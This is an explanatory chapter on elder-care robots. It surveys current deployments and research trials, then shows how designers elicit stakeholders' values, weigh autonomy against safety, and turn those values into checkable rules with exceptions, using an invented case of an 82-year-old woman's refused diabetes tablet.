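# Specifying values and designing for the worst case in elder-care robots

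## What care robots do and what a designer must specify

An elder-care robot is a machine that senses an older person's surroundings and acts on them, to help that person through the day or to relieve their carers. Some have a voice and a screen for a face, some have an arm, and some are closer to furniture, such as a bed that turns its occupant. Governments fund them mainly because carers are scarce. Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, cites an estimate that China will be short of more than five million care workers within five years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* reports projections that Korea could be short of 990,000 by 2043.

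Before a care robot enters a home, its designer must write a specification of everything it should achieve and everything it must never do. This is harder to write for a care robot than for a factory arm, because the person beside the robot may be frail or confused and often cannot do without its help.

### What is in use and what is still research

Reminding and monitoring are the most settled kinds of work. Origo's *Már robotok vigyáznak az idősekre Kínában* (2026), relaying Chinese state media, reports that a district of Hefei, in eastern China, fitted sensors last year in more than 600 homes of older people living alone, most of them at least eighty. If a front door stays shut for more than 24 hours, or a smoke detector goes off, a community worker gets an alert by phone. Staff follow up about a dozen alerts a day. A mobile robot works on the same pattern as these fixed sensors, sending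 a signal when a condition is met so that a person can go and look. laSexta's *Una solución a la soledad* reports that Barcelona has bought 600 robots, 500 of them for private homes, that remind people about pills and raise an alarm after a fall. Korea is moving more slowly. It will test sensor-equipped homes in 400 households and plans to bring mobile care robots into homes only from 2030.

Some care robots also provide company. Shenzhen Nursing Home began introducing robots in 2019, and the state-run newspaper Global Times describes machines there that recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess with residents. Li Junlan, a market analyst quoted in the same article, says large-scale use is still developing.

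Care robots give less physical help than photographs of them suggest. At a nursing home in Wuzhen, robots bring meals and medicines to residents. The home's director told Chen in an interview that a mobile shower system lets one carer bathe a bedridden person, a job that used to take two. In Shenzhen, a wheeled humanoid delivers supplies and folds clothes. These machines carry objects or give a carer a better tool, but a person still handles the resident's body.

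Robots that feed, dress or lift people are mostly found in laboratories and exhibitions. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) lists a portable feeding unit and a bed that shifts its occupant's posture among the devices at a Seoul showcase. At another Korean event, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a feeding robot that had spent a month in a home, and Tamon Miyake of Waseda University presented humanoids that change a person's posture and help with dressing (The Korea Daily, *Care Robots*, 2026). Two older Japanese research robots built to lift people, RIBA and Robear, never got past the prototype stage, according to the Chinese technology commentator 脑极体 in *护工不是人* (2026).

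People in the field disagree about why. 脑极体 blames a lack of data, because nobody can let a robot make ten thousand mistakes on a human body to learn how hard to hold it. Liu Xiangquan, who heads a robotics department in Beijing, is more hopeful in 聯合新聞網's *銀髮福音 陸機器人認穴按摩*. He thinks turning, moving and washing people are comparatively easy to hand over, since the procedure is fixed. But he also says that today's care robots respond poorly to sudden events. Even in a fixed procedure, such events are common when a frightened person is halfway out of bed. Global Times' *Eldercare reveals genuine commercial momentum behind China’s robot boom*, an opinion piece that defends the industry against talk of a bubble, also concedes that humanoids may not do much of the caregiving soon.

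### The Stretch robot in New Hampshire homes

The University of New Hampshire has run one of the few trials that put a fully autonomous robot into the homes of people with dementia. Its researchers used Stretch, a wheeled robot from Hello Robot with a slim mast, one telescoping arm and a gripper. Arthanat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, report on five couples who each had the robot for one to six months. In four of the couples, one partner had dementia; the fifth couple volunteered to try an early prototype.

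The system receives data from sensors and cameras around the home. The team adds a map of the house, recorded messages and written guidelines on how to help this particular person. Software combines these into a description of the current situation, for example that the person is in the living room, the robot is on its charger, no alarm is active and it is time for morning exercise. A planning program compares that description with the guidelines to determine whether a care service is due. If one is, a second program follows a behaviour tree, a branching plan that sets out which step to try and what to do if it fails, and the robot drives over and plays the message or video. Another module checks all the others for faults.

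The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story, describes a care robot in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. The robot prompts him to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicines, and to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. The whole protocol hangs on the wall. His wife Brenda, who uses a wheelchair, can now go out for groceries. Brian said the prompts "just really kind of set me free almost."

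That is encouraging, but it comes from a man of 59 who lives with his carer, and all five couples in the paper lived together too. The Stretch 4 in the Marquis home can hold out a bottle for someone to drink through a straw, but the services that Arthanat and colleagues list are reminders, alerts, on-screen help and exercise videos. The trial therefore tested a mobile robot that reminds and monitors, and has little bearing on robots that touch people. Downs, in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, a poster on two of the couples, found that the robot gave frequent reminders and lightened the carers' load but did not function at the level of a human carer. In *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), the computer scientist Momotaz Begum calls the robot "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". Her team plans a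 larger randomised trial.

### The terms a designer needs

An *objective* is the state of affairs that the robot is there to bring about. One of Downs's couples wanted the husband or wife with dementia to use the microwave independently. The objective is a meal that the person has heated alone, and a robot that plays an instruction video to someone who then gives up has not met it. Small differences in wording matter because a robot built to ensure compliance will be pushier than one built to remind. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes a robot that reminds a person about a missed medicine and, after a few attempts, alerts a human carer. The university's later *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026) describes a robot that "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts.

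*Rule-based behaviour* follows conditions and responses that people wrote down. In the microwave example, if the person stands there for longer than a set number of seconds, the software treats this as a sign of confusion, and the robot comes over and shows the video. Anyone who reads the rule can see in advance that the robot will also come over when the person is just waiting for the soup.

A *learned policy* is a mapping from what a robot senses to what it does, obtained by training on data or in simulation. CBS News' *Inside China's relentless race to develop humanoid robot helpers* describes an operator at a centre in Wuhan who steers a humanoid's arm through pouring water into a cup. He had recorded 500 repetitions and expected to need hundreds or thousands. The robot learns the movement from such recordings, without anyone programming details such as the angle of its wrist, so nobody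 can look up what it will do with an unfamiliar cup.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that software can pick the option with the highest number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tablet is due during a favourite television programme. Taking the tablet after the programme, without an interruption, scores 10. Taking it because the robot interrupted scores 7, and forgetting it scores 0. Interrupting always works in this example, so it is worth 7. If the robot waits, the person will forget with probability *p*, so waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 8, so the robot waits. When *p* is above 0.3, it should interrupt.

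A *reward function* is the numerical signal that a learning robot is trained to maximise. It is meant to represent what people want, but it can do so badly. Irene Veglison, who tested the Barcelona robot, told laSexta that when it asks whether she has done her exercises, she says yes even when she has not. If a designer rewarded a robot for every yes, training would favour whatever way of asking gets the most yeses, and the score could stay the same even if people stopped exercising.

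A *constraint* is a limit that the robot may not break, however great the benefit, such as "Never hand over a second dose on the same evening." A heavy penalty in a utility function is different because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, and *risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The Associated Press story mentions a humanoid that trips and falls near a person with limited mobility. The hazard is the heavy machine on two legs. In another invented example, the humanoid falls on someone once in 20,000 hours, and the broken hip scores 1,000 for severity. A wheeled robot bumps a shin once in 100 hours, and the bruise scores 1. Over 1,000 hours, the fall contributes 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and the bumps contribute 10 × 1 = 10, so the fall is the greater risk although it is 200 times rarer. If the person's skin tears easily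 and a tear scores 20, the bumps contribute 200 and become the greater risk, even though neither machine has changed.

### Why ordinary assumptions about users fail

Most products rely on assumptions about the user that their designers seldom write down. A kettle, for example, is safe enough if its user notices that something is wrong and moves away, says so in words, remembers tomorrow what she learned today, and can put it in a cupboard if she dislikes it.

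Frailty leaves little margin for error. A person with a stiff joint or poor balance may also be unable to step aside when they see a robot's arm coming, or may fall trying. Sanborn mentions a man recovering from a hip fracture who sometimes tried to get out of bed at night, which was dangerous even without a robot nearby.

Confusion makes a person's words and habits weaker evidence of what she knows or wants. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tried a therapy robot with five people who had dementia and found that its speech recognition often failed to understand them. A spoken "stop" command does not protect a person if the robot mishears it. Designers cannot count on instruction either. Among 104 Koreans over 65 living in the community, 41.3 per cent worried that a care robot would be hard to use. In the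 same group, 31.7 per cent were uneasy about a robot touching them.

People who depend on a care robot can't simply do without it, so a woman who needs it to bring her water can't easily send it away for nagging her about shoes. Their dependence also means that many robots rely on help from a relative whom the designer forgot to mention. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), nine people with dementia completed nearly half of a week's daily therapy sessions with a robot at home. The researchers consider that better than carers usually achieve, but family members often helped to start the sessions, and someone who lives alone would not have that help.

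The evidence is skewed towards easier users. Arthanat and colleagues excluded couples where the person with dementia was non-compliant or had a history of anger or aggression that put people or equipment at risk. Where someone in a severe stage could barely interact, they directed the robot's help at the carer. This was prudent for a pilot, but a product on open sale will also be used with people the pilot would have excluded, including some who would have qualified a year earlier, before their dementia progressed.

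### A woman of 82, a tablet and a cardigan

An invented case illustrates these difficulties. A woman of 82 has diabetes, mild dementia, fragile skin and a stiff shoulder. She lives alone, but a nurse visits and she has a wheeled, one-armed robot similar to Stretch. The version of Stretch in *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) stood 141 cm tall and could lift 1.5 kg, enough to carry a glass of water or a cardigan but not to hold up a falling adult.

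A care robot reminds a woman one evening to take her diabetes tablet, and she says she has already had it. She may be right, and the sensor by the bottle may have missed it, or she may be thinking of yesterday. She may also know she hasn't taken it and not want it because it upsets her stomach. Some diabetes tablets can push blood sugar dangerously low if a person takes them twice, so insisting can do harm, but so can not following up. Existing systems handle similar situations by repeating the reminder a few times and then calling a carer.

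A robot is helping a woman into a cardigan when the sleeve catches partway up her arm. The pull on the gripper rises, but the cloth hides her arm from the camera. The cuff may have snagged on her thumb, or her shoulder may have reached the end of its range. Pulling harder might free the sleeve or tear her skin. Stopping is also risky, because the sleeve still connects her to the robot and she may lose her balance if she turns to get away. No robot in the New Hampshire trial dressed anyone, and robot dressing is still at the research stage.

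The designer has the same work to do in both situations, and should set the limits before training the arm. A team that trains the arm first will be tempted to choose limits it can already meet.

1. Find out which values the robot must serve, by asking the woman, her nurse and anyone else with a proper say, and expect their answers to conflict.
2. Write those values as rules that a machine can follow. "After a few attempts" needs a number, and "she refused" needs a definition.
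3. Score and weight what the rules leave open, such as a disturbed evening against a late tablet.
4. Decide how far to trust the resulting numbers, and what the robot should do where they may be wrong.
5. Set physical limits, including limits on contact force, for the worst credible case: the most harmful situation that the designer has reason to think can occur in use. For the cardigan that means fragile skin and a caught thumb on a bad morning.
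6. Keep the arm within those limits while she twists, pulls back or stumbles.
7. Train the behaviour that nobody can write down, such as drawing cloth over a bent elbow, and search for its failures before she meets them.
8. Choose, for each part of the job, between written rules and learning.
9. Judge what the evidence supports, and tell her and the nurse which risks remain.

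## Finding out which values the robot must serve

Before writing any rule about the tablet, the designer has to find out what the people around it care about. *Value-sensitive design* is a method for doing so. A team looks for the values of everyone the technology will affect and takes them into account from the first plans to the finished product. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition it takes from Friedman and colleagues, who developed the method. The people affected include some who never use the robot. A woman may tell her robot about her son's debts, for example, so the son has a stake in where that information goes.

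Critics object that a team can follow the method faithfully and still have no grounds for preferring one value to another. The philosopher van Wynsberghe (2016) answers them in *Service robots, care ethics, and design* with a care-centred version of the method. She takes its values from care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities between people rather than from consequences or duties.

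### Describing the care that the robot will join

The care-centred framework has five components, which a team fills in for one piece of care at a time. *Context* is the place, such as a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home. *Practice* is the activity, such as lifting, bathing or, here, the evening tablet. *Actors* are those who take part, so a patient alone with a robot is a different situation from a patient with a robot and a nurse. *Type of robot* records whether the machine assists, enables or replaces someone. This can change without a change to the software, as when a manager cancels the nurse's evening phone call because the robot is there, and an assisting robot becomes a replacement.

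The *moral elements* come from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages and pairs each with a quality. Someone notices a need (attentiveness), takes it on (responsibility), does the work (competence) and finds out how the person received it (responsiveness, or reciprocity). A robot can detect that a woman's pill box is still closed and remind her at the right time. If it then logs "reminder delivered" and nothing more happens, nobody has found out how she received the care. This last stage matters most on an evening when she refuses, because the tablet may be upsetting her stomach.

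Van Wynsberghe sets out six steps. The team observes current care, works out which values it serves, and identifies who is responsible for what. It then describes the robot, describes the same care with the robot in it, and compares the two accounts to make recommendations. The team repeats the process if there is a new prototype. Van Wynsberghe wants the account of current care to be realistic rather than ideal, so that people can see where a robot would be welcome. Suppose that when the woman refuses her tablet, the nurse makes tea and asks again ten minutes later. The team would probably not think to list the tea as a requirement. A robot that only repeats its reminder would remove the tea, and comparing the two accounts gives the team a chance to notice.

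She also requires that a care practice meet a need, not merely a want, and that the person receiving care take part intentionally. A person in a coma, she writes, needs and deserves care but cannot at that moment take part in this way. Read strictly, the second condition means the method barely covers the care of people with very advanced dementia, although their carers have at least as much use for a method as other carers do.

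### Asking about one task at a time

Five kinds of people should have a say about the tablet. The resident has to take it. Her family worry about her and often organise the help. The nurse knows what a missed or doubled dose does, and the manager decides whether anyone is on duty to answer an alert. The engineer knows what the sensor by the bottle can and cannot detect. Asking them separately before bringing them together is sensible, because the resident may not want to say in front of her daughter that the daughter's worrying bothers her more than the tablets do.

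To find out which values a robot should serve, Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed 23 people in a Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The robot would remind residents about therapy and walk them there. The researchers split its job into six tasks, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over at the therapy room. In each interview, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, the interviewer first asked open questions about what mattered in each task, both as staff do it now and as a robot might do it. The interviewer then showed people 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and asked them to pick the three most important for each task and say why.

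The order is worth copying, because showing the cards at the start would have suggested answers to people. The researchers identified 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. One of these eight, individuality, meaning attention to a person's own needs and preferences, was the second most frequently mentioned value. The researchers then held two 90-minute focus groups, one with staff and a bystander and the other with three residents and a carer. In both, the researchers acted out parts of the job with an actual robot.

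Asking about individual tasks also reveals differences that a general question would miss. Everyone supported privacy, but one resident was content for a robot to enter the bedroom if it knocked first and then explained itself, while another said it should not enter without permission.

A value that people seldom mention can still take priority whenever it conflicts with another. Ranking values by how often people in the Swiss home mentioned them would have put competence first and autonomy well down the list. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that safety came up throughout the job, whereas autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused to go to therapy. When the groups discussed refusal, they all agreed that the resident's decision should stand, even though therapy would do the resident good.

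Refusing therapy raises a similar problem to refusing a tablet. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that she and her colleagues always try at least twice, and she doubted that a robot could tell when two more sentences would help and when there was no chance. Staff also wanted to be told about each refusal. The researchers therefore suggest that the robot explain the benefits, accept the decision and notify staff. They recommend much the same for residents who want to walk back to their rooms alone, although one carer said that safety comes first in this case.

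The compromise of notifying staff replaces a conflict over autonomy with one over privacy. The same researchers recommend that a robot ask for consent before sharing health information. If a resident refuses the therapy and also refuses to let the robot tell staff, the robot must either violate her privacy or leave staff without information they want.

### When autonomy gives way to safety

ACCOMPANY, a European research project that began in 2011, tried to settle such priorities in advance. Its robot was Care-O-bot, a mobile machine with an arm that could fetch things, give reminders and call for help. Draper and Sorell (2012), in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use*, proposed six values for judging it:

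- *Autonomy*: being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them.
- *Independence*: being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- *Enablement*: having the means of realising goals and choices, or access to them.
- *Safety*: being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- *Privacy*: being able to live as one chooses without being watched.
- *Social connectedness*: keeping up with the people one is close to, and being able to meet new people of one's own choosing without danger.

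These definitions separate ideas that people mix up in everyday speech. A woman who can no longer open a pill bottle has lost some independence but no autonomy, because she can still decide whether to take the tablet. A robot that opens the bottle for her supports her enablement. If it also reports each opening to her daughter, it reduces the woman's privacy.

Draper and Sorell argue that a user's autonomy should normally take priority over other values, including safety. Many risks lead to minor harm or none, and a person may reasonably accept a week of bruises rather than spend her life sitting down. If every small danger justified interference, an old person would have few decisions left. They accept that what counts as minor changes with age, since a fall that is trivial at 45 may not be at 90. But they hold that a robot should not obey a request to throw its user off the balcony, and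 that it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. They suggest that a tablet sensor could alert the user instead of a distant carer, leaving her free to take the tablet or not.

The researchers then tried out the project's ideas on 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, family carers and professional carers met in separate groups. The researchers gave them four invented stories in which a robot's user disagreed with somebody, and did not show them the six values. In one story, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's prompts to walk and tells her nurse that she is moving about. In another, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and does not want the robot to tell his daughters-in-law.

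Most participants looked for an agreement. Older people talked of compromise, family carers of persuasion and professionals of negotiation. One professional thought Marie should be able to shift her exercise around her television programmes. If no agreement was possible, participants tended to let the older person's wishes prevail. The clearest exception was a fall, when the predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help, whatever the person had said. Zhong and Schmiedel also summarise the result as putting autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

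Participants also worried about how a robot would try to persuade people. They mostly accepted reminders about prescribed medicine. Some saw an advantage in a machine that does not get tired or embarrassed, but others feared that it would keep pressing a person until she gave in, which they regarded as coercion. Many doubted that a robot could persuade anyone and assumed that a person would have to step in.

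There are reasons for some caution about the agreement between the theory and the groups. The researchers who had proposed putting autonomy first also coded the transcripts, partly by looking for their six values. Participants were judging stories, not a robot they had lived with. The project's intended user was also still cognitively able, with memory just starting to decline. Participants saw failing mental abilities as a possible reason to give someone's choices less weight, particularly where safety was involved.

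### The same robot in a hospital and a care home

Landuyt's master's project in Delft, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), shows how much can go wrong in turning stated values into a robot's design. He joined a Dutch robotics company and applied van Wynsberghe's method to how Tiago, a wheeled robot with arms, moves along a corridor. He interviewed 19 people, including robotics engineers and care staff, and found that these two groups used the same words for different things.

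One engineer said that "attentiveness is a trigger", meaning that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed and sends an alarm. A carer, asked about the same sort of contact, described a feeling that something is moving along with you. For nurses, responsiveness meant that the patient feels heard and perhaps starts to talk back, while for engineers it meant that you press a button and it clicks. Responsibility meant relieving staff of work to one group and legal liability to the other. Landuyt does not claim that all nurses or all engineers talk like this, and part of his material from care staff came from questions he asked in passing. Still, such differences could do damage in the tablet case. If the robot is required to respond when she refuses, an engineer can meet the requirement with a polite "OK", while the nurse was expecting someone to ask what was wrong. An easy remedy is for whoever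 uses a value word to also describe what a visitor would see if the robot got it right.

The engineers told Landuyt that they wanted to build something patients needed, but that they hardly thought about values while programming. They said they checked with users only at the last chance because nothing in their process required it sooner. He partly blames the care-centred method, whose steps go from describing the robot to evaluating it and skip the months of building in between. Some values enter the design during those months without anyone choosing them. For example, fixed numbers in program code that he inherited weighted keeping to a consistent passing side 5.5 times as heavily as making progress towards the goal.

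Landuyt next compared two ways of driving. The standard software held its course and reacted late when someone was in the way, while the yielding alternative began to curve aside early. He asked 20 people from different institutions to compare the two in a busy hallway, a narrow passage and an emergency. People from hospitals strongly preferred the standard robot in the hallway and the passage because it kept its lane, and they often found the yielding one erratic. In the elderly-care setting, people saw the standard robot's stopping and waiting as a failure to engage, and the yielding robot as attentive. In the emergency, nearly everyone chose the yielding robot because it cleared the space faster.

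Landuyt's measurements do not explain these preferences. Hospital people preferred the standard robot even though it moved much more abruptly. Its median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about 12 to 14 m/s³ in the hallway and the passage, compared with 3 to 4 m/s³ for the yielding robot. Care-home people found the yielding robot considerate, but it frequently came within 45 cm of a person. The preferences also did not determine which settings to use. For care homes, Landuyt recommends a wide safety margin around people in one place and a narrow one in another.

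The 20 judges included seven care workers, four support staff, three managers, three engineers and a doctor. Only two represented users or their supporters, so the care-home verdict mostly reflects the views of people who work in care or technology. The same problem affects a roboticist's remark to Landuyt that noise often does not matter in homes for the elderly because so many residents are hard of hearing, since residents who wear hearing aids might disagree. Even so, the study is a good reason not to reuse one setting's list of values in another. A robot that reports a refused tablet in a nursing home summons someone from down the corridor, but in a private flat at nine in the evening the same message may reach a nurse who is across town with another patient.

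### Whose values count

Draper and Sorell put the older person's choices at the centre. They argue that an old person is as much an adult as a middle-aged one, so anyone who wants to treat her differently needs a reason. Stiff joints and forgetfulness aren't good enough reasons, because younger people with the same troubles keep the right to make their own mistakes. Draper and Sorell explicitly exclude people with a cognitive impairment, so their argument only partly covers the woman with mild dementia. She may be able to say that she hates interruptions during her programme, but unable on some evenings to weigh up what a second dose would do. The designer should ask her about each matter separately, and leave it to her nurse or doctor to judge which decisions she can make.

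The people with the greatest impairments are seldom asked what they value. Five of the 23 people in the Swiss study were residents. The researchers invited residents after an information session, which probably favoured those well enough to come and interested enough to stay. A member of staff also accompanied the residents' focus group. This may have been unavoidable, but it made the group a poor setting for complaints about staff. Someone who cannot manage an interview can still show what she minds. A designer who sits in on a few evenings can see whether she turns away from the camera, or stiffens when someone hands her a tablet without speaking.

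The usual substitute is a relative, but relatives are not always good guides. In the ACCOMPANY groups, family and professional carers tended to expect that older people would have trouble accepting a robot. The older people did not object to its presence and went straight to discussing what it should and shouldn't do. In the Swiss home, residents connected respect with being allowed to decide for themselves, whereas two of the three relatives thought the robot should have some authority because residents might not follow it otherwise. Relatives also have their own interests, and all three disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. That preference is fair, but the designer should record it as the relative's, not the resident's.

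Professionals also disagree among themselves. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who put two dilemmas to carers and medical staff. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignores a robot's reminders to take medicine, but they disagreed about a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted the filming to stop as soon as the person asked, while carers thought they could not do their job without it. Staff time is behind many of these disputes. One professional in the ACCOMPANY groups said of Louis that if he would not accept an alert when he fell, they could no longer support him at home.

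Better engineering can resolve some of these conflicts. After the bathroom study, Kim's team designed software that analyses the movement of a person's joints without storing camera data, which removes much of the objection to filming. Other conflicts would remain even if the robot worked perfectly. In one ACCOMPANY story, Nina's robot refuses to help until she says please, and participants disliked what it had been programmed to do. Better sensors also cannot provide a nurse to answer an alert, or make consent genuine when the alternative to the robot is no help at all, a danger that Draper and Sorell also mention. To tell the two kinds of conflict apart, the design team can imagine the robot working perfectly and see which objections remain. A perfect pill sensor would settle whether the woman has taken her tablet, but not whether her daughter should know.

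### A list for the refused tablet

The answers should be written up on one page that everyone involved can read. The page needs a date, because needs change, and a name beside each wish, so that nobody's wishes are mistaken for someone else's. The example below is invented, like the case, and assumes that the woman has a daughter in another town.

| Value | Who raised it | What it means for the evening tablet |
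|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The woman | She may say no. The robot does not hold back other help to change her mind. |
| Calmness | The woman, the nurse | No prompting during her programme, or once she is upset. |
| Privacy | The woman | Her daughter does not receive a record of every refusal. |
| Safety | The nurse | No second dose on the same evening, and no run of missed doses that nobody knows about. |
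| Responsiveness | The nurse | Somebody asks her why she refused, and listens to the answer. |
| Competence | The nurse, the engineer | The robot does not treat "no tablet detected" as "no tablet taken". |
| Social connectedness | The daughter | She wants to know that her mother is all right, and would rather hear it from her. |
| Efficiency | The manager | Evening alerts go out only when the nurse on call can do something about them. |

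Conflicts, with what the group has agreed and what it has not:

- **Her refusal and her health.** The woman wants her no to end the matter. The nurse wants to hear about it. They agree that the robot will not keep pressing her, but not on how soon the nurse should know.
- **Her word and the sensor.** She says that she has had the tablet, and the sensor has no record of it. The nurse would sooner risk a missed dose than a double one. The woman dislikes having a machine doubt her.
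- **Her privacy and her daughter's peace of mind.** The daughter asked for a message after every refusal, and the woman said no. She has agreed to a weekly phone call.
- **Asking why and having the staff to do it.** The nurse wants a person to follow up each refusal. The manager has one nurse on call for the whole district. The engineer cannot solve this, and the manager has not yet decided.
- **What she says in the morning and what she says at night.** Over breakfast she asked the robot to remind her and not to take her first no too seriously. In the evening she tells it to go away. Her nurse and doctor still have to say which of the two should count on an evening when she is confused.

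## Writing the values as rules

A nurse could use the page of values for the evening tablet as it stands, but a robot could not, because "she may say no" does not specify what counts as a no, what the robot should do next, or when it may ask again. *SLEEC rules* are a format for specifying these details. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of norm a rule may serve. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposed the format, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home.

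A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a default response and, if needed, a list of exceptions in a fixed order. Each exception begins with "unless" and usually has its own response.

### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

The team starts by listing the principles that matter for the job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. It then matches each principle to something the robot can do. Software cannot sense autonomy, so the team picks a stand-in that it can sense, such as a spoken instruction. Some rules are not worth writing yet, such as a rule about distress for a robot that cannot detect it. Once the team has a simple first rule, it asks carers, lawyers, users and others where that rule could do harm, decides which value matters most in those situations, and adds an exception. Then it checks the longer rule in the same way.

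In the dressing example, the first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but she may be half dressed. The team therefore adds an exception in which privacy outweighs autonomy. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. Being refused may upset her badly, so a further exception lets her state of mind outweigh her privacy, and the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed.

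Some people will dislike this result, because a person with dementia who is very upset may be the least able to judge who can see in from the street. But a daughter who objects can point to the clause she wants changed, even if she is not a programmer.

### The exercise rule, clause by clause

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes follow a strict programme of diet and exercise. One rule covers a patient who has stopped moving during a training session. In slightly simplified wording:

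- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after a minute's rest
- UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions, IN WHICH CASE encourage them
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged them, IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how they would like to go on
- UNLESS the exercises have caused a physical problem, IN WHICH CASE suspend the session, tell the patient and alert the nurse

The default and the encouragement both serve the patient's health, which is the reason for the session. The question on the screen puts the patient's wishes first, even if that means less exercise because the patient might choose a longer rest or a drink of water. The final clause puts avoiding harm first and keeps the patient informed.

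The robot follows the last exception that applies, but an exception applies only if every condition before it is also true. Let C₀ be the trigger, C₁, C₂ and C₃ the exceptions, and O₀ to O₃ the matching responses. The robot must carry out Oᵢ when C₀ to Cᵢ are all true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false.

If a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, the robot encourages her. If she still does not continue, it asks on the screen what she would like to do, and if her knee also hurts, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. Another patient finishes all ten repetitions, and then his knee starts to hurt. Because he did not do too few repetitions, C₁ is false and the software does not check for pain. After a minute, the robot shows him the next exercise.

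De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem and would not interrupt sessions needlessly. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. That division is reasonable for a heart attack but less convincing for a sore knee, which may not be severe enough for the main program to react to but which a nurse would still want to know about. Their mealtime rule has a similar weakness. Its final clause alerts the nurse if a patient who is not ready to eat risks dangerously low blood sugar, but the software reaches that clause only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets only a reminder to eat, unless another part of the software raises the alarm.

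### A rule for the refused tablet

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a rule for refused medicine. It divides medicines into critical ones, such as insulin, and non-critical ones, such as vitamins. If someone refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot accepts this, and it calls for support after ten refusals in a row. If the medicine is critical, the robot administers it despite the refusal and calls for support within a minute, or within two hours if the urgency is low. The researchers write that interviews with professionals are still to come.

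This rule would suit the 82-year-old woman badly because she wants her refusals to be final. Also, if the nurse has marked the tablet as critical and the software treats "I've already had it" as a refusal, the robot will try to give her a second dose, which is the mistake the nurse fears most.

The code also differs from the English rule, so a nurse who had approved the English version would not have approved what the robot does. In the English version, the robot waits two hours before acting if the urgency is moderate or low. The code allows two hours only for low urgency, so a medicine of moderate urgency falls under the one-minute limit. Even when the urgency is low, the code requires action *within* two hours, so the robot may act at once.

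An invented rule that follows the woman's own page of values more closely might be:

- IF the tablet is due, the sensor by the bottle has no record of it and she turns down the reminder, THEN ask whether anything is wrong, offer the tablet once more after half an hour, and note her answers for the nurse
- UNLESS she says she has already taken it, IN WHICH CASE do not offer it again that evening, and note the dose as unknown, not as missed
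- UNLESS this is the third evening running without a confirmed dose, IN WHICH CASE message the nurse on call and tell the woman about the message

On Monday she says, "Not now, it upsets my stomach." Neither exception applies. The robot tries again half an hour later, she refuses again, and the nurse will find the complaint about her stomach in the notes.

On Tuesday she says she has already taken the tablet, so the robot does not offer it again. If she is wrong, she misses a dose, which the nurse considers a smaller risk than a double dose.

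On Wednesday the woman says, "No. Go away." It is the third evening without a confirmed dose, and anyone reading the rule would expect the nurse to get a message. The nurse gets none because the woman has not claimed to have taken the tablet, so the first exception does not apply and the software never reaches the clause about the third evening. The robot comes back with the tablet half an hour later.

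Swapping the two exceptions does not solve this, because the nurse would then get her message on Wednesday but not on a third evening when the woman says she has had the tablet. A better solution is to make the count a separate rule: IF this is the third evening running without a confirmed dose, THEN message the nurse on call and tell the woman. Both rules then apply on Wednesday, and neither can block the other. The disadvantage is that the two rules might clash with each other or with the rest.

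### Checking a set of rules

Written as a rule, the manager's wish about evening alerts might read: IF the nurse on call is with another patient, THEN do not message her. On most evenings the robot can obey both this rule and the rule about missed doses. If the nurse is with another patient on the third evening without a dose, the robot must break one of them.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, call this a situational conflict, and they developed a method called N-Check for finding such problems before anyone uses the robot. N-Check translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a course of events that makes all the formulas true together. If there is none, the solver can prove it. The method looks for several kinds of fault:

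| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that can never apply without a breach | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and must not open them within 40 minutes of a request. |
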